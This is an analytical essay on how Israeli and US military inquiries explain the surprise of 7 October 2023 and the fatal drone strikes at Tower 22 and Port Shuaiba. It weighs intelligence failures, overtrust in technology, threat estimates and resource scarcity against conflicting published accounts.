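The army published its main findings in February 2025. Shoval (2025), in *The verdict is clear*, counts 77 reports by 238 investigators and notes criticism that the chief of staff was in effect investigating himself. One central inquiry found that nobody had "detected any sign of this event in advance" and called the surprise worse than the one in 1973. It blamed a deeply rooted belief about Hamas, years of deception by Hamas, and a policy of managing the conflict instead of resolving it.

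Turgeman's committee reviewed 25 of the army's investigations, judged some of them unsatisfactory, and reported in November 2025. It named six causes:

- a mistaken view of the threat from Hamas
- the failure of intelligence to understand the threat and give warning
- the lack of attention to Jericho Wall
- a flawed organisational culture
- a lasting gap between the threats the army defined and its preparations for them
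- poor decisions and deployment on the night itself

The committee said the army already had enough information to justify an alert, so the surprise did not come from a lack of it. This seems to contradict the earlier inquiry's finding that nobody had seen any sign, but both can be true if that inquiry meant that nobody knew an attack was coming that morning. Turgeman's version is more useful, since Vav, the observers and the plan had all pointed towards such an attack. Still, the evidence must look clearer in hindsight than it did among thousands of other reports.

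Trust in technology is not among the six causes, but other investigators and critics give it more weight. Roni Numa, the retired general whom the army appointed to investigate Jericho Wall, said in July 2026 that some units had believed speech-to-text software could replace Arabic-speaking listeners (Israel National News, *October 7th massacre*, 2026). Such software can transcribe words, but a listener who knows the speakers and their culture may notice that they are nervous or joking. New Lines Magazine argues that wiretaps, cameras and facial recognition had replaced information from human contacts.

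Unit 8200 concentrated on senior Hamas leaders and, as a matter of policy, did not follow lower-ranking commanders, so it missed the order spreading to thousands of people overnight. Better knowledge of the equipment would not have changed that policy. Nor did software stop anyone from understanding the plans, which Numa himself described as having lain on Israel's doorstep for nearly a decade.

Some of the former officers Lappin interviewed blame military doctrine. Hanan Shai says that the army had organised itself to deter its enemies with precise strikes rather than defeat them. Others emphasise government policy. The army's inquiry found that Israeli governments had strengthened Hamas by letting Qatari money into Gaza and treating Hamas separately from its Palestinian rivals. Three months before the attack, Netanyahu told the army to concentrate on Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank and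 to reduce tension around Gaza. That instruction helps to explain where the army sent its troops, but the army had also told politicians for years that Hamas was deterred, so its mistaken advice and the government's convenient policy reinforced each other.

If the officers on the telephone at 03:00 had known how easily an attacker could blind the barrier, they would probably still have gone back to bed. They did not expect an attack, and 671 soldiers seemed more than enough to stop 70 men even if every camera failed. Their belief about Hamas therefore explains their decisions that night better than overtrust does. The planners, however, dismissed an invasion by thousands as unrealistic partly because the barrier was in the way, so their trust in it probably helped to produce the figure of 70. If they had understood its weaknesses better, they might have judged the Jericho Wall plan feasible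 years earlier, when there was still time to send more soldiers.

### The unfinished state inquiry

None of the army's inquiries examined politicians' decisions. The state comptroller, Matanyahu Englman, who is Israel's public auditor, had begun to do so. But in June 2026 he said that a High Court decision had frozen eight of his reports, four of them on the core of the failure, according to Arutz Sheva's *מבקר המדינה* (2026). He said he had refused petitioners' suggestion that he publish without the chapters on personal responsibility. On 29 June the court ruled against his handling of the reports, according to Arutz Sheva's *חקירת מחדלי ה-7 באוקטובר* (2026). A report he published the next day covered the evacuation of the wounded, not the missed warnings. In early October his post was vacant, according to Ynet's *Warnings ignored* (2026).

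Netanyahu had long opposed a state commission of inquiry, which can summon witnesses and whose members the judiciary selects. He proposed a commission whose members politicians would choose. After an election in October 2026, parliament voted 65 to 50 on 25 November to advance a bill for a five-member state commission. Karmel's *Knesset advances bill establishing state commission of inquiry into October 7 failures* reports that the commission would cover events from the end of the 2014 Gaza war to January 2026 and would have to publish an interim report within a year of its creation. The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026) reports that the bill had to pass three more readings.

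## The morning of 7 October 2023: recognising the attack and sending reinforcements

At 06:31 on 7 October 2023, two minutes after the first rockets, field observers watching cameras on the Gaza border reported Hamas fighters approaching the fence. Six minutes later the Gaza Division declared its highest alert for an infiltration. Yet most reinforcements arrived only between 09:30 and 10:00, and none entered the kibbutz (communal village) of Nir Oz until the attackers had left. The cameras and observers helped raise the alarm quickly. Most of the delay came afterwards, while officers worked out the size of the attack and tried to get troops to the right places.

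### The size of the attack and the course of the day

Ynet's *Minute by minute, IDF orders issued in response to 1st wave*, which draws on the army's inquiries, reports about 5,500 attackers, 114 breaches in the fence, and 3,889 rockets and mortar shells over the whole day. Fox News, citing the army, reports 5,000 to 5,600 attackers and 4,696 rockets and mortars. In July 2024, The Times of Israel's *Failure and slaughter* still put the number of attackers at about 3,000. The counts may differ partly because some include civilians from Gaza who followed the fighters in. Middle East Eye's *Israeli army concludes Hamas defeated it on 7 October* gives 114 as the number of places attacked, not breaches, and puts the number of soldiers on the border at 767 instead of 671.

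The attackers came in three waves. According to Ynet, 1,175 crossed by 07:00 and about 600 more by 09:00. The remaining 3,700 or so, two-thirds of the total, crossed after 09:00, more than two hours after the army learned of an infiltration.

Most of the times below come from Ynet. The times of the alert declarations and of most reinforcements' arrival come from *Inside Oct. 7's fateful hours* (Shoval, 2025), which describes an army inquiry that was still unfinished. Other times come from The Jerusalem Post and *How the Israeli Air Force was caught completely off guard by Hamas* (Ilnai, 2025), which uses the air force's draft inquiry.

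| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:29 | Hamas begins firing rockets and mortars |
| 06:31 | Observers report fighters near the fence |
| 06:37 | The Gaza Division declares the infiltration alert |
| 06:43 | Southern Command declares it |
| 06:48 | The General Staff's headquarters in Tel Aviv declares it |
| 07:14 | An air force drone carries out the first strike |
| 07:26 | Headquarters receives the division's request for every available combat unit |
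| 07:30 | Headquarters has by now called on all regular forces |
| 08:47 | The first reinforcements to arrive by air land near Be'eri |
| 09:30–10:00 | Most reinforcements arrive |
| About 10:30 | Aircraft begin firing along the whole border |
| About 12:00 | Senior officers realise that the division has collapsed |
| About 13:00 | The assault largely stops |
| 17:00 | Southern Command announces that it has regained control |

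Soldiers killed the last attacker inside Israel three days later.

### Why soldiers went to the shelters

Hamas opened the attack with 1,014 rockets and other munitions in 20 minutes, according to Ilnai. Troops near Gaza expected rocket fire, and their drill was to take shelter. A barrage can begin either a rocket attack or an invasion, so this one gave them little evidence of which was under way.

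The army had once trained soldiers to prepare for a ground assault when mortar fire began, because the fire might be the start of one. Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* traces the radio code "purple rain", the order to man their positions, to the years when Israeli troops held part of southern Lebanon. By 2023 most soldiers understood it simply as a rocket alert. At 06:30 on 7 October, a soldier at the Nahal Oz base, 850 metres from the fence, filmed others laughing in a shelter, some still in their sleepwear.

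The rocket warning was correct, but the drill these soldiers had learned dealt only with rockets. The inquiry found that they had never practised defending the base against a ground attack.

Hamas had planned for its fighters to reach Nahal Oz within 15 minutes, because it had calculated that a tank would need that long to arrive. About 65 of them were there by 06:45, according to *15 minutes that sealed Nahal Oz's fate* (Shoval, 2025). The base had 162 soldiers that morning, only half of them combat troops.

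### What happened to the cameras and guns

Ilnai reports that Hamas sent explosive drones to destroy the defences along the fence, including cameras and remote-controlled machine guns, but quotes a source who says the drones did no significant damage. Other accounts describe serious losses. Zitun's *'40 minutes too late'* reports that an accurate attack on the observation towers near Nir Oz disabled two of the three surveillance posts at 06:45. Ilnai's source and the other accounts may both be right, since the source may have meant only drones that crash into their targets, and Hamas also had drones that dropped explosives, which it used against tanks near Be'eri.

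It is unclear how many of the remote-controlled guns the drones disabled. Detailed accounts of the fighting at Nahal Oz, Nir Oz and Be'eri credit riflemen, tanks and aircraft, but not the guns, with stopping attackers.

Cameras also need people to watch them. The third surveillance post near Nir Oz kept transmitting, but no headquarters behind the front processed its footage. The cameras at Nahal Oz stayed useful for longer, and observers there reported an explosion at the fence at 06:33 and another breach at 06:38. At 06:42 their commander, Captain Shir Eilat, gave all forces in the area a full description of where each side was. But the observers worked in a command post on the base, within a 15-minute run of the border, and planners had protected the building only against rockets and mortars. By 07:08 attackers were approaching its door.

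### Why headquarters underestimated the attack

The alert may have misled senior officers about the size of the attack. Its code name, Parash Pleshet, was also the code name of the army's scenario of about 70 attackers, and Ynet reports that when the division declared the alert, it assumed an attack of that size at four to eight places. Senior officers therefore learned early that an infiltration had begun, but not that it was far larger than the one they had planned for.

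While Hamas was attacking the division's headquarters at Re'im, Southern Command and the General Staff kept relying on the division's commander, Brigadier General Avi Rosenfeld, for updates, according to The Jerusalem Post. It did not occur to them that he might no longer know what was happening. He never reported that his division had lost, although at 09:47 he telephoned the air force's second-in-command and begged for help. The army's inquiry, quoted in Lappin's *‘There was no focal point on Oct. 7'*, concluded that the division's defeat "was not understood in real time".

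| Level | What its people knew |
|---|---|
| Observers at Nahal Oz | Fighters at the fence at 06:31, and dozens of attackers crossing by about 06:40 |
| Gaza Division | An infiltration by 06:37, which it took to be a small one |
| Southern Command | Eight infiltrations by 07:10 and 15 by 07:30 |
| General Staff | A first report at 06:45 or 06:48, then reports on 55% of incidents at 08:29, about 60% at 10:00 and 85% at 11:30 |
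| Air force | For the first two hours, what it took to be a limited number of infiltrations |

The sources disagree on some of these figures. Ynet says Southern Command knew of 15 incidents by 07:00, half an hour earlier than in Shoval's account. The Jerusalem Post says commanders knew of about 40% of the 114 breaches by 07:30, which would be about 46. The percentages may instead refer to incidents under way at the time, as Ynet's do, in which case 15 would be 40% of about 38.

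Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, and the two generals who ran operations under him were also away from headquarters, travelling in from home, while a colonel directed the response in the room. One of the two generals, Shlomi Binder, lived on the Golan Heights and gave orders by telephone on the drive down, stopping at times to avoid losing the signal. A camera recorded his arrival at 08:47. In video shown to journalists, officers shout across the room to find out where the attackers are.

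The inquiry into Binder's division found that a continuous video call kept the General Staff and Southern Command coordinated. But two headquarters can have the same understanding of events and both be wrong, especially if both rely on the same officer for much of their information.

### Aircraft without anyone to guide them

At about 04:45 the air force received orders to send one more attack drone to Gaza and to have two attack helicopters in the south by 08:00. The officers on duty did not ask why. When the attack began, two attack drones were available over Gaza and a third soon joined them. According to Ilnai, these drones were the only aircraft in the area for the first hour and a half.

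The air force had also planned for the wrong kind of attack. From 07:50, fighter jets bombed the exits of tunnels it had expected attackers to use, but the tunnels were empty because Hamas had come above ground.

Pilots usually depended on soldiers on the ground to tell them who was an enemy, but in many places there were no soldiers. The inquiry criticised pilots for "excessive obedience" because they kept to the normal approval process for too long. The air force commander, Tomer Bar, eventually allowed them to attack along the whole border without asking for approval. Ilnai gives the time of this order as 09:30 and Ynet as 09:40, while The Jerusalem Post gives 10:05 or 10:20, depending on whether the account comes from the air force or Southern Command.

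Yaron Finkelman, the head of Southern Command, told investigators that an earlier discussion with the other commands could have brought these strikes forward by an hour and a half. That might have stopped many of the people who crossed after 09:00, but it would also have increased the risk to hostages. Helicopter crews at Nir Oz killed one hostage, Efrat Katz, by mistake and wounded others, so procedure was only one reason for the pilots' hesitation.

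### Who asked for help, and where it went

Requests for help began within minutes, through whatever channel still worked. At 06:38 observers at Nahal Oz tried to call for mortar fire on a breach, but communication problems and fighting at the mortar crews' outpost prevented it. At 06:42 Colonel Asaf Hamami, commander of the division's southern brigade, radioed for special units and standby squads. Be'eri's security chief told the army that fighters on motorcycles were heading for the kibbutz.

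When the division's request for every available unit reached Tel Aviv at 07:26, a senior officer replied that all units were on their way. He added, "Open routes for them and direct them where needed," but the division could no longer do this reliably. At 08:00 Finkelman asked for more troops, and headquarters decided to send two-thirds of the forces guarding the West Bank.

Headquarters therefore agreed fairly quickly to send help, but the troops then had to assemble and drive south. One of the division's emergency reserve battalions was on an exercise on the Golan Heights. Hamas fighters had also taken road junctions. They killed many soldiers at a junction on Route 232, the main road to the southern villages, because the soldiers didn't expect to meet an enemy before they reached the villages. Other soldiers took different roads to different villages, and headquarters didn't know they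 had changed course.

Many troops stopped in Sderot, a town near the northern end of the border, after a video of armed men in a pickup truck there spread online. Shoval reports that the village of Nirim had ten times as many attackers as Sderot, but troops reached it only after the last attacker had left. Sderot also lay on the route south, and congestion there lasted until almost 11:00. Help tended to go to places where people could still send messages and pictures, and these were not always the places in the most danger.

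Some officers moved without waiting for orders, and Turgeman's committee later commended them for it, according to Israel National News. Their initiative brought soldiers to the fighting sooner but made it harder for headquarters to know who was where.

Troops who arrived did not always fight at once. At Be'eri, 13 soldiers from an air force special unit had joined the battle by 09:03, but no other army unit reached the kibbutz until about 13:30. The Times of Israel reports that many soldiers later gathered outside, some waiting for their commanders and others under orders to evacuate civilians instead of fighting. Residents had been reporting the battle since early morning, but the army did not clearly understand what was happening there until the afternoon.

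### Nir Oz, where help came after the attackers had left

Nir Oz lay about three kilometres from Gaza, off the main road, with no military outpost in between. Attackers killed 47 people from the kibbutz and took 76 to Gaza, nine of them already dead. The times come from Zitun.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:45 | The sector loses two of its three surveillance posts |
| 06:49 | The first attackers reach Nir Oz |
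| 06:57 | About 150 attackers take over the kibbutz |
| 07:05 | Hamami has died near Nirim, and nobody commands the area |
| 08:46 | Two companies with 150 soldiers reach Ma'on Junction, two miles away |
| 09:00 | The local security squad's last battle ends |
| 09:22 | An attack helicopter arrives, comes under fire and has to land |
| 09:55 | A tank crew kills two attackers at the gate and leaves for another battle |
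| 11:15 | A special forces team on its way to Nir Oz runs into an ambush at Ma'on Junction |
| 12:30 | The last attackers leave |
| 13:10 | Border Police officers enter the kibbutz |

At first, soldiers stationed nearby headed for the fence instead of the villages, because the division's standing procedure gave priority to the border. Captain Omer Wolf reversed that priority at 07:08 and died in battle 20 minutes later. By then attackers had pinned down much of his battalion at its bases.

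The soldiers at Ma'on Junction had the best chance of rescuing people at Nir Oz. They could have walked the two miles there in about 40 minutes, arriving while attackers were still abducting people and before the attackers began burning houses at 09:47. The soldiers would have faced several hundred attackers, and they had orders to go elsewhere. But no commander told them what was happening at Nir Oz, so nobody weighed a rescue there against their existing orders.

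The special forces team fought at the junction for an hour and a half and lost its commander. It then went to Re'im and Be'eri, which were sending more and more distress reports, while Nir Oz had stopped sending any. An earlier account, The Times of Israel's *IDF probe finds it failed to properly respond*, adds that Southern Command did not tell the Operations Directorate about the team's diversion, so nobody sent another force.

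Fifty-three soldiers died at the Nahal Oz base, where reinforcements arrived late even though observers and commanders there kept reporting and senior officers knew from the start that the base was in trouble. Ynet's *Minute by minute* counts 14 drone strikes and six helicopter strikes inside the base, with many more nearby. But it dates the first reinforcements to 12:00, and the later Ynet account puts the arrival of the first special forces at 13:30.

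### What the inquiries praised and criticised

Investigators praised the observers at Nahal Oz for reporting calmly as attackers drove towards them. They also approved of the base commanders' decision to send soldiers to protect nearby villages, even though this weakened the base. At Be'eri and Nir Oz, they credited residents and local security squads with slowing the attackers for hours.

The inquiry into the Operations Directorate found that most decisions in the first hours were reasonable, but that the directorate's operations centre "failed to produce an accurate situational assessment". Shoval reports that the inquiry found Binder had acted calmly and correctly. This verdict deserves some caution because the inquiry covered events only from 06:29 and left the night's decisions to a separate investigation by an officer whose post was parallel to Binder's. Turgeman's committee also considered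 the investigation of Binder's division incomplete, according to Ynet.

Finkelman accepted five criticisms of his conduct, including that he was slow to seek wider help from the air force and gave too little attention to the southern villages. Investigators also criticised the special unit at Be'eri for withdrawing to the entrance with its wounded while residents were still fighting.

### Did overtrust delay the response?

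Officers showed little sign of "overreliance on technology" in how they recognised the attack that morning, though Lappin reports that Bradley Bowman, an analyst at an American think tank, names it among the themes of the army's findings. Nobody waited for a sensor to confirm what a soldier had seen, and the division declared its alert within eight minutes of the first rockets. Even if the officers had known exactly how often the cameras failed, they might have gained very little time.

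The officers mainly placed too much trust in another headquarters. Because Rosenfeld had not reported a defeat, they assumed he was still in control. This resembles an omission error, but the silence came from a person rather than an automated system, and officers misread it because they could not imagine Hamas defeating a division so quickly. Damaged communications made the mistake harder to correct but don't fully explain it, since Rosenfeld could still make phone calls and observers and residents were still sending reports.

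The shortage of nearby troops would have caused a long delay even with perfect information. If headquarters had understood the attack at 06:31 and called every unit then, instead of finishing the calls at 07:30, the troops who arrived between 09:30 and 10:00 might have come as much as an hour earlier. Attackers had taken Nir Oz by 06:57 and were inside the Nahal Oz base soon after 07:00, so this would not have saved either place. It could still have prevented many later killings and abductions if someone had sent the troops to the right villages.

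Overtrust may have contributed to that shortage years earlier, because confidence in the barrier had led the army to post fewer soldiers on the border. Shoval reports that the sector had one more company that morning than the standard required, but planners had set that standard with a small infiltration in mind.

The air force had also come to rely more on drones and had closed several attack helicopter squadrons. On 7 October, 44% of its attack helicopters were not in working order. Its inquiry concluded that the helicopters were much more effective than the drones that day, partly because they carried cannon and could build a better picture of the battle. This was more a case of choosing equipment for a different kind of war than of trusting automation too much, because people controlled the drones remotely.

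## Tower 22 in 2024 and Port Shuaiba in 2026: warnings and requests before two fatal drone attacks

On 7 October 2023, Israeli officers called for more troops after the attack had begun. Soldiers at Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, asked for better defences against drones months before they were attacked. The US Army refused, and on 28 January 2024 a drone killed three of them. On 1 March 2026, another drone killed six soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Survivors say they had also asked for better defences, but the defence secretary denies that anyone turned them down. No alarm sounded at either place before the explosion.

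### Four minutes at Tower 22

Tower 22 housed about 350 troops near Jordan's borders with Syria and Iraq, and supported an American garrison at Tanf, 13 miles away in Syria. Iran-backed militias had attacked US positions in Syria and Iraq since the start of the Gaza war, but had largely left Tower 22 alone. Most of the details below come from a Washington Post account of the Army's investigation, carried by Stars and Stripes (2025).

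Tower 22's only defences against drones were electronic jammers, which disable a drone or throw it off course by disrupting its signals. Jammers may do little against a drone that follows a preset route without outside signals, and the base had no weapon that could shoot one down.

Just after 04:00, the base received an intelligence report that a Telegram channel linked to local militias had posted about plans for a drone attack. The second-in-command told the night watch to "stay vigilant". At 05:30 the watch team was following an American drone as it came in to land. A minute later their radar picked up an unknown object approaching from the south, but the team's attention and a powerful surveillance camera stayed on the friendly drone. At 05:35 the attacking drone hit the living quarters, where most of the troops were asleep, killing three people and wounding more than 70.

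The radar gave some warning, but the crew failed to work out what it meant. They told investigators they had seen no drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought too far away to matter. Their radars did not classify objects, so the crew had to judge each one themselves. Responsible Statecraft quotes an early assessment that the drone may have been missed "due to its low flight path". A low approach might explain a faint or late echo, but the final investigation put more weight on the crew's failure to assess the object at all.

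The investigators gave several reasons for that failure. The crew worked 12-hour shifts and suffered from "cumulative exhaustion". Their training and battle drills were inadequate. An enlisted soldier led the night shift instead of an officer, although the Army considered night the most likely time for an attack. The crew were also unsure who could make important decisions. The attackers may also have timed the strike to coincide with the landing. Skitka's students had similarly missed gauge readings while a moving target held their attention.

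Four minutes would have been enough for many people to reach a bunker, even if the crew had spent the first minute checking the object. Even a small chance that it was an attacking drone justified sounding the alarm, because a false alarm would only have interrupted people's sleep. Soldiers would eventually start ignoring alarms if false ones were frequent, but that morning the crew had a recent and specific warning.

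### Why one base may have to go without

Four months before the attack, Army Central, which oversees US Army operations in the Middle East, refused to send Tower 22 an air defence system that could shoot down drones. The investigators found that only one was available and that troops in the United States needed it to prepare for deployments. Tower 22 also asked for a radar that was better at detecting drones but did not get it.

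Such a refusal can be reasonable if the system does more good elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that it would raise Tower 22's chance of stopping a drone from 20% to 70%. If it stays in the United States, crews bound for ten other bases can practise on it, which raises the chance at each of those bases from 60% to 70%. If all the bases are equally likely to be attacked, training is the better use, because ten gains of 10 percentage points outweigh one gain of 50. But if Tower 22 is more than twice as likely to be attacked as each of the others, the system should go there. The decision therefore depends on how each base's risk compares with the rest, which a regional headquarters can assess but soldiers at one outpost can't.

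The Army ranked Tower 22 as less at risk than other bases, partly because militias had seldom attacked it. That record was weak evidence of low risk, because an enemy can choose its targets. If the Army sends its best defences to the bases that militias have already hit, the less defended bases become more attractive targets.

The ranking also needed revisiting because it dated from four months before the attack, around the end of September 2023, which was probably before the Gaza war and the militia attacks that followed. In October a drone came down just outside Tower 22's perimeter, and over the next few weeks soldiers saw smaller reconnaissance drones that they struggled to detect or disable. By then the Pentagon was rushing extra defences to the region, but Tower 22 still had only jammers in January.

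Investigators criticised Tower 22's leaders for failing to "visualize risk" and to appreciate how likely an attack was. The Washington Post noted that commanders above them had made the same mistake. The local leaders were still responsible for the state of the night watch, but they had asked for better equipment. Their superiors had also ranked the base low, which gave them little reason to expect an attack.

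It is uncertain whether the missing equipment would have saved anyone. A weapon that can shoot down drones is only useful if its crew recognises them, and the crew on duty did not recognise this one. The better radar might have helped more. Tanf's air defences did shoot down another drone some time after the attack, but by then everyone was on alert. Afterwards the Army made much cheaper changes. It cut the night shift to eight hours, assigned more leaders to the base and held more training. The Army could have done all of this as soon as it refused the request, because none of it depended on the one available air defence system.

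### The move to Port Shuaiba

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. About a week earlier, US commanders had moved most American troops in Kuwait to Jordan and Saudi Arabia, further from Iran's missiles, according to CBS News' *Army survivors of deadly attack in Kuwait dispute Pentagon's account* (2026). Soldiers called this getting "off the X". But several dozen members of the 103rd Sustainment Command, an Army Reserve unit that managed supplies for the region, stayed in Kuwait and moved from Camp Arifjan, a large base, to Port Shuaiba.

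The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. soldiers killed in Iranian drone strike on operations center* (2026) places the soldiers' new operations centre in the middle of a civilian port, more than 10 miles from the main Army base. Commanders were spreading out their forces so that Iran could not hit too many people at once. The Army's report, as described in The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), treated the port's commercial role as a deterrent to an Iranian attack. Planners also thought the port's oil facilities and its closeness to Kuwait City, about 30 miles away, would keep it off Iran's target list, according to KJLH's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*.

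In effect, the unit gave up some protection in the hope of being a less likely target. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Iran attacks a headquarters at Camp Arifjan, where defences stop nine attacks in ten. The chance of a hit is then 5%. At a port with no defences, every attack gets through. Moving there makes the soldiers safer if the chance of an attack is 3%, but four times as likely to be hit if it is 20%. The planners could therefore accept the port's weaknesses only if they were right about what Iran would attack.

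### The all-clear and the strike

The times below come from press accounts of the Army's report, and the detail about small drones comes from soldiers' sworn statements.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February, 22:00 | The first air attack alarm sounds, and troops take cover |
| Overnight | Small quadcopter drones hover over the port, and some explode nearby |
| 1 March, 07:00 | A third alarm sends the troops back to the bunkers |
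| About 09:38 | A loudspeaker announces the all-clear |
| Just before 10:00 | A drone hits the roof of the operations centre and explodes |

Survivors told CBS News that the morning's alarm was for a ballistic missile, which flew over the port. They said the all-clear came at about 09:15 and the explosion about half an hour later. After the all-clear, they took off their helmets and went back to their desks. Some soldiers heard an unusual sound for about ten seconds before the drone hit, too short a time to reach a bunker.

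The all-clear could have been correct when it was given, because the drone could have taken off afterwards. The port is about 65 miles from Iran, and a drone flying at an illustrative speed of 100 metres a second would cover that distance in about 17 minutes.

The harder problem was that soldiers had no dependable warning of drones. Military officials told CBS News (*Military questioned use of makeshift office space in Kuwait*) that the siren had worked all week, but that in earlier incidents some drones were already inside the base when it sounded. If a siren sounds too late for half of all drones, its silence only halves the odds that one is on the way. The troops had to leave the bunkers at some point to manage supplies for a war, and they had no workplace that could survive a drone that arrived without warning.

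After the strike, soldiers drove the wounded to Kuwaiti hospitals in borrowed vehicles, partly because the keys to the evacuation vehicles were in the destroyed building. A US official defended the preparations in The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*, saying the port had six medical personnel for 165 soldiers, twice what a rifle company of 140 would usually have. This comparison leaves out doctors and transport. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded, said the port had no doctor and only one ambulance, and that one of the dead might have survived with better care.

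### Whether the port had any defences

The day after the attack, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said a "squirter", meaning a weapon that slips through air defences, had hit an operations centre "that was fortified". His spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had 6-foot (1.8-metre) walls. These were concrete barriers around a building about as wide as three trailers. Major General John Hinson, who oversaw logistics in the region, told investigators the barriers were 3.6 to 4.5 metres high. Barriers of either height protect against blasts from the side, such as from a mortar shell landing nearby, but the drone came through the building's thin roof.

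The dispute over air defences is harder to settle. A survivor told CBS News that the port's ability to defend itself against drones was "none". Two officials said there was no American system there for shooting down rockets or drones, though Kuwait had interceptors nearby. WSOC-TV's *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'* reports that the port's only American air defence was a Patriot battery near Camp Arifjan, which was poorly suited to shooting down drones. The Army maintains in its report that every US base in Kuwait had "layered defence capabilities" against both missiles and drones.

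The Army's and the survivors' statements could both be true if the Army was counting the distant Patriot and other regional defences while the survivors meant equipment at the port. But Outlook India's *Iranian Drone Attack On US Troops In Kuwait* cites a Washington Post report that investigators found several drone defence systems at the port, none of which detected the drone, which directly contradicts the survivors. The Army has not published a list of what was there, and an investigator might count sirens or jammers as "drone defence" when a soldier who wanted a weapon that could shoot would not.

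The Army blames the failure partly on the drone. People familiar with the investigation said it was a jet-powered version of the Shahed, an Iranian attack drone that US forces had little experience of countering, according to Kommersant's *WP* (2026). It dived from above instead of flying straight in, and carried new technology that they said was impossible to detect at the time. If so, an extra counter-drone weapon might not have helped, because its crew would still have had to detect the drone. A stronger roof, or a headquarters further from Iran, would have reduced the danger whether or not anyone saw the drone coming.

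Hegseth's argument that a few weapons always get through leads to the same conclusion. The Army said Iran launched thousands of attack drones. Defences that stop 95% of them would still let through 50 in every thousand, so a commander should expect some hits and protect people against them. In January the Pentagon had published guidance on this, recommending nets and hardened overhead cover.

### Requests and warnings before the strike

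Army investigators established that commanders had refused two requests at Tower 22. For Port Shuaiba, the best public evidence is sworn statements in the Army's report, quoted by WSOC-TV. Other claims come from interviews, including those in CBS News' *Troops say Army ignored request for more medical support before deadly attack*, and nobody has published the documents that would confirm them.

| Request or warning | Public evidence | Reported response |
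|---|---|---|
| Request for a counter-drone system | Sworn statements by several soldiers | One soldier heard that it was "not a priority" |
| Request for overhead cover | A soldier's sworn statement | Refused because another site had priority |
| Request for more medical staff and supplies | Anonymous accounts by two soldiers | Ignored, according to the soldiers |
| Report of small drones watching the port | Sworn statements and an interview with Major Billy Key | Key knew of no action |
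| Intelligence from January that Iran would attack the port | Accounts by unnamed sources | The Army's report cites intelligence that the port was an unlikely target |
| Warnings to senior officers about weak defences | Ramsbottom's interviews and complaint | "Don't worry about protection", according to Ramsbottom |

In a letter to the head of Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, US senator Baldwin (2026) quotes Hegseth as telling a hearing on 21 July that "there was not a single drone or defense request denied at any level." The sworn statements about overhead cover and the counter-drone system contradict him. He might have meant only formal requests, since soldiers could have asked in a meeting and never received a written refusal. Ramsbottom himself said it was unclear whether anyone had formally requested or ordered a counter-drone system, according to Hindustan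 Times' *Injured US soldier claims Pentagon ignored warnings before Iran attack in Kuwait* (2026). This explains the statement about overhead cover less well, because the soldier gave a reason for the refusal.

The alleged warnings are less certain. Baldwin cites soldiers who told The Washington Post that their unit had assessed the port before the move and found it unsuitable. Ramsbottom claims in his complaint that a commanding general dismissed warnings about drones at least three times, according to IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait*. In his interview he described warning his superiors twice, though he may have been referring to different conversations. Other soldiers gave very different accounts of what they were told about the threat. One told investigators that briefers had rated it "pretty low" because the unit was small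 and had a refinery around it, and another had received no threat briefing. Senior officers may have seen the January intelligence when most soldiers did not, or analysts may have disagreed.

### What the inquiries have published

The Pentagon announced an investigation on 3 March. The Army first assigned it to a mid-ranking officer in the unit that had been hit, and later to a more senior officer at Army Central, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lawmakers will investigate Iranian attack that killed 6 U.S. troops* (2026). Both assignments kept the inquiry within the chain of command that had ordered the move. The investigators finished in June, and officials briefed the families in July.

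The Associated Press obtained the report on 2 December. It has nearly 400 pages, more than 50 of them completely blanked out. In the readable parts, the investigators conclude that the Army made "every effort" to prevent deaths, and recommend commendations but no discipline. An official said the investigators' task was to establish the facts, not to look for wrongdoing. It is unclear whether the Army will examine possible misconduct. After Tower 22, by contrast, officials told one victim's family that four officers faced disciplinary action.

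Members of Congress have opened their own inquiries. Senator Elizabeth Warren, Representative Pat Ryan and other Democrats announced one on 30 July and asked the Pentagon to reply by 12 August. Baldwin asked for the full report by 18 August. Ramsbottom sent his complaint to the armed services committees on 13 November. The same day, Senator Richard Blumenthal demanded a classified briefing and every assessment of the port's defences, according to CBS News' *Army whistleblower alleges senior military officials ignored warnings ahead of deadly attack*. Democrats have said they will investigate the conduct of the war after they take control of both houses in 2027. Ryan read the Army's report in early December and said it had failed to establish who was responsible.

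Lieutenant General Patrick Frank led Army forces in the Middle East during both attacks. He has since become Central Command's second-in-command, and President Trump has nominated him to lead Northern Command. KJLH reports that the Senate moved his confirmation hearing to 10 December.

As of early December 2026, the public still had no access to:

- the full Army report, including the redacted findings
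- a separate classified review of the intelligence warnings and the port's defences, which Baldwin has requested
- the classified technical report on how the drone avoided detection
- the unit's assessments of the port before the move
- any written requests for equipment, and the replies

The technical report will probably stay secret, because it could help Iran avoid other radars. Releasing the requests and replies would do more to settle the argument over who was responsible.

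### Trust, a low estimate of the threat, or scarcity

American officials expressed great confidence in their regional air defences. In *US soldiers were killed in Iranian drone strike on operations center*, Boone reported that Parnell called them "the most extensive Air Defense umbrella in the world". In April, Hegseth told senators that Central Command had taken "every possible measure" to protect its troops, a claim that an unnamed US official told The Intercept (2026) was obviously untrue. However, both men were defending the Pentagon after the attack, so their words are poor evidence of what the planners had believed in February. Ramsbottom remembers a remark made before the attack, "Don't worry about protection", but the speaker may have trusted the air defences or assumed that Iran would not attack the port.

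Officers told the Associated Press that Hinson and the unit's commander, Brigadier General Clint Barnes, went ahead with the move although they knew the port lacked drone defences. The two generals were following orders from Army Central and Central Command. If this account is right, overtrust in automated defences does not explain their decision, because they already knew about the weakness. It might explain their superiors' decision, if officers at Central Command thought the Patriot near Camp Arifjan protected the port. The published evidence doesn't show whether they did.

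There is better evidence that planners rated the threat as low. According to the Army's own report, they chose the port because they thought Iran was unlikely to attack it. If that estimate rested on sound intelligence, the move was a defensible risk that turned out badly. But some soldiers say analysts had already listed the port as a likely target. If so, planners either did not see the analysts' work or discounted it.

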